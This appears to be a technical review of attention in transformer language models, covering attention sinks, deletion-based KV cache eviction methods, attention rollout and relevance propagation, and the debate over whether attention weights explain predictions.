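These cosines are small, but their effect grows when a head averages many tokens. Suppose every ordinary value has length 1 and the sink's value has length 0.2. If a head spreads its remaining weight evenly over many ordinary tokens, the differences between their values cancel, and their average has length $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. The cosine between this average and the sink's value is −0.45. With three quarters of the weight on the sink, the ordinary tokens add 0.112 to the output along the direction of their average and the sink subtracts 0.067, leaving 0.045.

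Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that sinks exist to produce this cancellation. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so many small weights on irrelevant tokens can add up to an unwanted push in the shared direction, which the sink counteracts. As evidence, they set the sink's value to zero in one head and found that all its short outputs then pointed roughly in the direction of the ordinary values. But this result is nearly guaranteed, because without the sink's value the output is a positive combination of ordinary values and so tends to point the way they do.

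An experiment on the whole model gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied the first token's value by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. If the sink only absorbed weight, shrinking its already short value should have made little difference, so this is good evidence that sinks are not entirely passive.

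It doesn't show that cancellation is the reason. Llama's first token is always the same marker and can attend only to itself, so its value in a given head is identical in every text. The sink therefore also adds a fixed vector, scaled by its weight, to the output, and later layers may have learned to rely on that vector as a kind of bias. Removing only the part of the sink's value that opposes the others would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The first token's average share is also positive, at 14.2%, so its terms support the layer's output more than they oppose it. This is possible despite the negative cosines because a sink with most of a head's weight can make up most of that head's output.

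The researchers also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is well below 1. Write $\alpha$ for the sink's weight, $v_1$ for its value and $\bar w$ for the weighted average of the other values, with weights rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$\|y\|^2 = \alpha^2\|v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(v_1 \cdot \bar w) + (1-\alpha)^2\|\bar w\|^2$$

With the lengths and cosines above, the output has length 0.2 when the sink has all the weight and a minimum length of 0.141 when the sink has three quarters of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the minimum at a sink weight below 1 to the opposing directions. But a sink value at right angles to the others would also produce such a minimum, at a weight of 0.83, so the curve alone is weak evidence of opposition.

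Models can also learn to work without an opposing sink. Gu and colleagues trained a model with an extra sink whose value was fixed at zero, and it predicted text as well as an ordinary model. The dependence that Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama may therefore be a result of its training rather than a requirement of softmax attention.

### Deleting tokens from the cache

Cache eviction directly tests the effect of deleting tokens. When memory runs short, an eviction method deletes the stored keys and values of some earlier tokens, and softmax redistributes their weight to the rest. Many methods keep the tokens with the largest attention weights. Others use the deletion formula, which also depends on the distance between the token's value and the head's output. If weights alone predicted the effect of deletion well enough, including this distance would not improve benchmark scores.

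Goel and colleagues added the formula to three weight-based methods, H2O, TOVA and SnapKV, and tested them on four Llama and Qwen models with caches of about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks such as question answering and summarisation, H2O improved by more than 30%, and the other two methods improved overall.

These gains show that the values contain useful information, but the gains don't depend on using the exact formula. A version that needs less computation replaces the head's output with the plain average of the cached values, and it gave the best LongBench results on the Llama models when combined with SnapKV. H2O adds up each token's weights over many queries, so Goel and colleagues used the rescaled totals in place of the weights, which means the result is not the deletion effect for any single query.

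Zhang and colleagues tested *DropKV* on texts of 128,000 tokens, keeping only 5% of the cache. SnapKV ranks tokens by weight, and DropKV uses the deletion formula. CriticalKV accounts for the values with a looser upper bound on the change in the output. The table shows average scores on RULER.

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | CriticalKV | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.84 | 79.57 | 78.72 | 82.00 |
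| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.01 | 76.68 | 77.43 | 83.77 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.02 | 77.72 | 78.06 | 85.40 |

On LongBench, DropKV led SnapKV by only 1.1 to 1.6 points. Nearly all of its lead on RULER came from two of the eleven tasks, both of which involve finding a particular item hidden in a long text. DropKV's use of the values may not be the only reason for this. Both methods score tokens using the last few queries of the prompt, but SnapKV sums the weights, while DropKV squares each deletion effect before summing. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.1 for a single query and almost none for seven others, and another has a weight of 0.02 for all eight. The second token has the larger sum (0.16 against 0.1), but the first has the larger sum of squares (0.01 against 0.0032). Squaring therefore favours a token that matters a lot to one query, which could help with hidden items even without the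 values.

In a more controlled comparison, Go and Park ran HeadKV with and without CriticalKV's token scores. HeadKV gives more of the cache to heads that an earlier analysis found important. With 10% of the cache, CriticalKV's scores raised RULER accuracy from 80.6% to 81.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1% to 74.9% on Mistral-7B. On LongBench, with 1.5% of the cache, the gain was 0.3 points for both models. Including the values usually helps, but the gain varies widely with the model and the task.

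Eviction also removes thousands of tokens at once, and their separate deletion effects don't simply add up, so the tokens with the smallest individual effects may not have the smallest joint effect. Finding the best set to evict is computationally intractable for long texts. Zhang and colleagues prove that ranking tokens one by one comes within a constant factor of the best choice if the vectors from the evicted values to the output all lie within a cone around one direction. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this condition held in about 91% of the cases they checked in Llama and Mistral and 77% in Qwen. The guaranteed factor is loose, typically 10 to 12, but when they compared the ranking with the true optimum on small sets of tokens, its median error was at most 1.16 times the smallest possible.

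Small weights can still add up to a large effect. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, used H2O to choose which 128 of 4,096 tokens to keep in LLaMA-3-8B. The deleted tokens had held less than 8% of the attention weight on average, but deleting them changed the head outputs by more than 20%. If $w$ is the deleted tokens' total weight, the old output minus the new one is

$$y - y_R = w\,(y_E - y_R)$$

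where $y_R$ and $y_E$ are the weighted averages of the retained and deleted values, each with weights rescaled to sum to one. In the experiment these two averages were almost at right angles. With a weight of 8%, right angles and equal lengths would give a change of about 12%, so the average of the deleted values was probably often the longer one. One likely reason is that the retained tokens included the sink, whose short value shrinks their average.

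### A later query can need a different token

The deletion formula is exact for one query, but an eviction method has to choose before it knows the queries that will follow. Of the quantities in the formula, only the token's value stays the same. The next query changes the weights and the head's output, and with them the effect of deleting each token. In the running example, the deletion effects have these lengths:

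| Query | Stored input 1 | Stored input 2 | Stored input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.76 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

A method that scores tokens with the query (2, 1) would delete stored input 2. If the next query is (−1, 2), deleting input 2 is the worst choice, since it changes the output from (−0.19, 1.67) to (−0.64, 0.88).

In language models, the difference between the prompt's queries and the answer's queries can matter more than the scoring formula. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had the model write short continuations of the prompt, scored the prompt's tokens with the queries from those continuations, then discarded the continuations. On Mistral-7B, with room for 128 tokens in the cache, the average LongBench score was 35.87 with queries from the prompt and 39.81 with queries from one continuation.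 Using several continuations raised it to 40.28, compared with 42.51 for the full cache. Bilal and colleagues describe the benefit of their deletion formula as minor by comparison.

Go and Park found that the heads that matter shift in a similar way. They ranked heads by how strongly each focused on a single token of the prompt, and compared early rankings with the ranking over the whole answer. The average correlation with the whole-answer ranking was 0.58 at the last token of the prompt and 0.77 at the first token of the answer. On programming tasks, where answers often open with formatting, the correlation was only 0.41 at the first token of the answer, but rose to 0.77 at the first token with actual content.

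Their method, PeekKV, therefore scores both heads and tokens at that first content token. Scoring the tokens with queries from the prompt instead lowered accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.6 points on RULER and 5.5 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Scoring the heads from the prompt as well brought the total losses to 11.2 and 9.8 points. PeekKV uses the deletion formula to choose tokens but scores each head by its largest attention weight on a single prompt token. Replacing that weight with the deletion formula did not improve the results.

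## From one attention layer to the words of the input

The additive terms of an attention layer show what each stored input added to that layer's output. They can't be read as each word's contribution to the model's answer, because a stored input comes from a single word only in the first layer. In later layers, its key and value come from a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with information from other words.

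### A word with zero weight that determines the output

Three tokens and two layers of unnormalised attention are enough to show the problem. Each token's vector has two numbers. In layer 1, the second token gives the first a weight of 1, and all other weights are zero. The head copies the first token's second number, 5. The transformer's residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input, then changes the second token's vector from (1, 0) to (1, 5). In layer 2, each token's first number is its key and its second number is its value. The third token's query is 1.

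| Token | Input vector | Vector after layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Value in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The output at the third token is 0×5 + 1×5 + 0×0 = 5. The first word has zero weight in layer 2, yet the output is its number, and changing that number to −5 changes the output to −5. A heatmap of layer 2 would highlight only the second token. The additive terms of layer 2 correctly give the contribution of the vector stored at that position, but that vector is not the same as the second word.

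A word can also change the weights in a later layer by changing the keys. Suppose the second word's vector is (1, 3), and layer 1 adds the 5 to its first number instead, which gives (6, 3). The weight on the second token in layer 2 is now 6, and the output is 6×3 = 18. If the first word's number were 0, the weight would be 1 and the output 3. The first word therefore changes the output by 15, although the value that layer 2 retrieves contains nothing from it. A word can change a later query in the same way.

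In this multiplying example, setting the second word's number to zero removes all 18, so the two effects add up to 33. The Shapley value splits the joint part equally and gives the words 7.5 and 10.5. Another option is to score pairs of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes such scores for fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because the same name occurs in the evidence.

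Other parts of the network also affect the output. Most transformers rescale each vector around an attention layer, for example by dividing by the root mean square of its entries. In the copying example, this turns (1, 5) into (0.28, 1.39) before layer 2, and the output becomes 0.38. If the first word's number were 10, the output would be only 0.20, because the larger number increases the divisor, which shrinks the second token's key along with everything else in its vector.

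Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to sums of contributions. If two words each add 1 to an entry, and a unit outputs only the amount by which the entry exceeds 1, the unit outputs 1 with both words and 0 with either alone. Two heads may also carry the same information, so blocking one path changes little. Or one head may write the opposite of what another writes and cancel it.

### Frozen attention weights

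One way to trace a word through the layers is to fix every attention weight at its value for a particular text. A model without normalisation layers or feed-forward blocks is then linear in its word vectors. Elhage and colleagues analysed small attention-only transformers this way in 2021. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the same view of a single layer.

For two layers with one head each, let $a$ and $b$ be the weights in layers 1 and 2, and let $M$ and $N$ be the heads' combined matrices $W_O W_V$. The final vector at token $t$ is

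$$z_t = x_t + \sum_j a_{tj} M x_j + \sum_j b_{tj} N x_j + \sum_j \sum_m b_{tj}\, a_{jm}\, N M x_m$$

The last sum covers what word $m$ contributes to token $t$ through token $j$. In the copying example, it contains the whole output, and freezing the weights correctly attributes 5 to the first word and 0 to the second. In the multiplying example, freezing the weights attributes all 18 to the second word and nothing to the first, because it holds fixed the weight that the first word changed. The equation is exact for the given text, but it doesn't predict what the model would do with a different text.

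Large models have too many paths to list. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any head or the residual connection at each layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, combinations of heads. Anyone interpreting the model has to add up the paths without inspecting each one.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the same paths but leaves out the matrices. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averaged the weights of all heads in a layer and gave the residual connection half the total:

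$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ is the table of averaged attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying these tables from the top layer down to the first gives each input word a share, and the shares sum to one. Rollout thus assumes that every head passes vectors on unchanged, that all heads matter equally, and that half of each vector comes from the residual connection. It also treats the attention weights as fixed and ignores feed-forward blocks and normalisation.

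Rollout requires weights that sum to one, so in the copying example we assume that the first and third tokens attend to themselves in layer 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Rollout then assigns the three words 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This captures the first word's contribution, which the top layer's weights don't show, but gives the largest share to the third word, whose vector is zero.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the top to each word. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Here, all three words get 0.5. For a text of $n$ tokens, the computation needed grows with $n^2$ for rollout and with $n^4$ for attention flow.

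They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation with this measure over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Attention flow |
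|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw weights do much worse after layer 1, as one would expect if mixing is the problem. But the raw weights of layer 1 do almost as well as rollout through all six layers, so on this task an interpreter could have read only the first layer. On a film-review task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlations with gradients were close to zero for all three methods, at 0.09 for raw weights in the top layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

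This model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with one, both methods would be biased towards the first tokens, and attention sinks make this bias much worse. Suppose every layer gave the first token 70% of the attention, which is roughly the average in Llama-3.1-8B. Each step of rollout would then keep 65% of the other tokens' combined share, and after the model's 32 layers about one millionth of it would be left.

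*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and compared it with a method that manipulates attention and observes how the prediction changes. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, and the manipulation method had 73.7. On images, rollout gave large scores to the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask.

Rollout also does not depend on which answer one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that an image classifier's rollout map is the same whichever class scores highest. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads instead of treating them equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the original averaging but states that "influence" refers only to what the rollout tables encode, not to how the model's internal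 vectors change.

### Measured residuals and normalisation

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended their method of measuring the length of each additive term to include the residual connection and the normalisation step. The extended method measures the residual connection's share, which rollout fixes at half. In the copying example, the second token's vector after layer 1 is the sum of (1, 0) from the token itself and (0, 5) from the first word. By length, the token itself contributes 17% and the first word 83%, whereas rollout assumes 50% each.

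The parts still sum to the normalised vector if we hold the divisor fixed. Dividing them by 3.61, the divisor for (1, 5), gives (0.28, 0) and (0, 1.39). But without the first word, the vector would be (1, 0) and the divisor would be 0.71. These parts, like the additive terms of a softmax head, therefore describe the sum correctly but do not show the effect of deleting a word.

### Relevance propagation through softmax

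Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the model's output to the input words. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, it treats the output as the total relevance and redistributes it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Each kind of layer needs its own rule, and the rules can preserve the total.

Attention is awkward for such rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the words. If a rule passes all the relevance of $a_j v_j$ to the value, it treats the weights as constants and has the same blind spot as frozen attention. A rule that gives part of the relevance to the weight has to carry that part back through softmax to the scores. If $r_j$ is the relevance that arrives at weight $j$, multiplying each score by its gradient gives

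$$R(s_j) = s_j\,\Big(r_j - a_j \sum_m r_m\Big)$$

These amounts generally don't add up to the relevance that arrived. They also change when the same constant is added to every score, even though softmax's output stays the same. For the second entry of the output in the running example, the scores 2, 1 and 3 receive −0.41, 0.10 and 0.31. If 10 is added to every score, they receive −2.48, 1.14 and 1.34. Carrying relevance through softmax therefore requires a further convention, such as a reference point for the scores.

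Integrated gradients doesn't need separate rules for each layer. It moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the input. The table compares the approaches on the two small examples. For integrated gradients, the baseline sets the words' second numbers to zero.

| Method | Holds fixed | Copying example: words 1 and 2 | Multiplying example: words 1 and 2 |
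|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the top layer | All lower layers | 0 and 1 | 0 and 6 |
| Frozen weights | All attention weights | 5 and 0 | 0 and 18 |
| Setting one word's number to zero | The other word | 5 and 0 | 15 and 18 |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and the path from it | 5 and 0 | 7.5 and 10.5 |

All the methods that analyze layers below the top one agree on a word's contribution when the word affects the output only through the values, but not when it acts through the attention weights.

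### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace made the best-known argument about attention weights using models that were not transformers. Most of their models mixed words with an LSTM that read the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer and a classifier. Their argument assumes that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

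To test the first premise, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed. They also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so each stored vector comes from one word. The table gives the average rank correlation between weights and gradients. Where it shows two numbers, there is one for each class.

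| Dataset | LSTM encoder | Each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Two-step reasoning puzzles (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | 0.68 |

The correlation is much higher without mixing, but this is partly a result of the design. When each stored vector depends on one word and the weights are fixed, the gradient for a word contains its attention weight as a factor. With the LSTM, each word also affects the vectors stored at other positions, which weakens this link. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as the truth about importance, but they note that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention weights.

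To test the second premise, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but both gave a prediction of 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where the decision depended on a few telling words and changing the weights changed the output.

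Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation experiment but criticizing the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately and inserted them into a trained model, though a trained attention layer might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole LSTM models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They also tested how useful the original weights were by replacing them with equal weights and by using them to guide a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

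| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word-by-word classifier, LSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
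| Word-by-word classifier, weights from a more extreme imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two news datasets, using equal weights lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the rest, the trained imitators matched the original model's accuracy, so equally accurate models with quite different weights exist. The imitators' weights differed less from the original weights than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text, and the weights of the more extreme imitators were poor guides on three of the four datasets.

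This shows that learned weights tend to fall on informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on them, because the guided classifier is a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention provides an explanation depends on whether explanations must be faithful to the model or only plausible to a reader. *Attention is not not Explanation* therefore weakens the evidence in *Attention is not Explanation* more than that paper's conclusion. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments.

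### Removing items at the attention layer

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a narrower question that doesn't depend on mixing. They measured the deletion effect of a softmax layer by setting chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaling the others to sum to one and running the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, and used a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby words, or no encoder.

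In recurrent models that attend to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it even less often. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence.

They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by the weight itself did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight often did slightly better still. If $u$ is the direction in which the classifier's decision changes fastest with the layer's output, the gradient with respect to weight $j$ is $u \cdot v_j$, so this product is $u \cdot c_j$, the contribution of stored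 input $j$ along $u$. The experiment is therefore evidence that a ranking of stored inputs should take into account their values as well as their weights.

Decisions changed after fewer removals in models with convolutional encoders than in recurrent models, and after fewer still in models without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention weights ranked the stored vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many stored vectors, so removing one vector leaves some of a word's evidence in the others.

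### What the objections apply to

Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction should use saliency methods, such as integrated gradients or relevance propagation, which follow the whole computation from the words to the output. Attention weights describe one step of that computation, where the stored vectors may already contain information from other words. Many saliency methods also take little compute, needing at most one forward and one backward pass.

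This objection doesn't affect the additive terms of one layer, because they don't describe contributions from input words. The weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found don't affect them either, because the comparison left out the values and measured importance at the input words. The objection from alternative weights is the same as the one from identifiability within one layer, and the same reply applies. Serrano and Smith's removals do apply within the layer, and they are evidence against using the weights to rank its inputs by importance.

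Later work described by Bastings and Filippova strengthens the objection for whole models. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention weight on certain words while still relying on them. As the copying example shows, this is possible when information can move to another position before the attention layer is applied. But the evidence about recurrent classifiers may not carry over to every model. Random attention weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights seriously damage translation, which depends more on attention.

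Saliency methods have their own weaknesses. Removing a word can produce a text unlike any in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text is strange. Bastings and Filippova also concede that one score per word explains a nonlinear model only in a very narrow sense. In the multiplying example, the scores 7.5 and 10.5 add up to the output but don't show that the words multiply each other.

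### Attributions built or learned from attention

Recent methods use attention weights as one part of an explanation. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of a class's score with respect to that weight, replace negative gradients with zero, and average the results over all layers and heads. They then use these averages as payoffs in a game whose players are the tokens, and compute Shapley values. Using these payoffs avoids running the model on many altered texts.

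In the simplest of Eggen and colleagues' three games, the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of its members' numbers in the row for the classification token. The model makes its prediction from this token. Each token's Shapley value is then its own number, as in unnormalised attention, so the game adds no information to the gradient-weighted attention. The method also adds up weights on the same position in different layers, as if that position always held the same word. It discards negative gradients, which hides tokens that counted against the class. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the values are only as faithful to the model as the simplified game is.

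Their other method looks for concepts instead of words. It uses a direction in the model's internal space that separates examples of a concept from other examples, and combines attention weights with how sensitive the output is to changes along that direction at each token.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a classification. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies the weight from the classification token to that token and the weight in the opposite direction. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on a third, and compared it with 13 other methods, including raw attention, rollout, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human annotators.

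| Test task | ExpNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.473 | 0.396 (Grad-CAM) |
| Grammatical errors (CoLA) | 0.468 | 0.356 (Grad-CAM) |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.398 | 0.350 (two relevance-based methods) |

Grad-CAM weights the vectors of the last hidden layer by gradients. The comparison favours ExpNet in two ways. ExpNet learned from marked words, many of them marked by another language model, while the other methods used none. It could also mark a different number of words in each text, whereas the others had to mark a number fixed for each dataset.

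The scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to BERT. ExpNet takes neither the values nor the classifier on top of BERT as input, so it would give identical explanations for two models with the same attention weights and opposite predictions. Mihaila defends the human standard, arguing that removal tests create unnatural texts and that a model can compensate for a missing word through other paths. But if a classifier relied on a misleading cue that no annotator would mark, a correct explanation would score badly against the human annotations. Sun warns that a persuasive explanation of this kind can give users unjustified confidence in a model's output.
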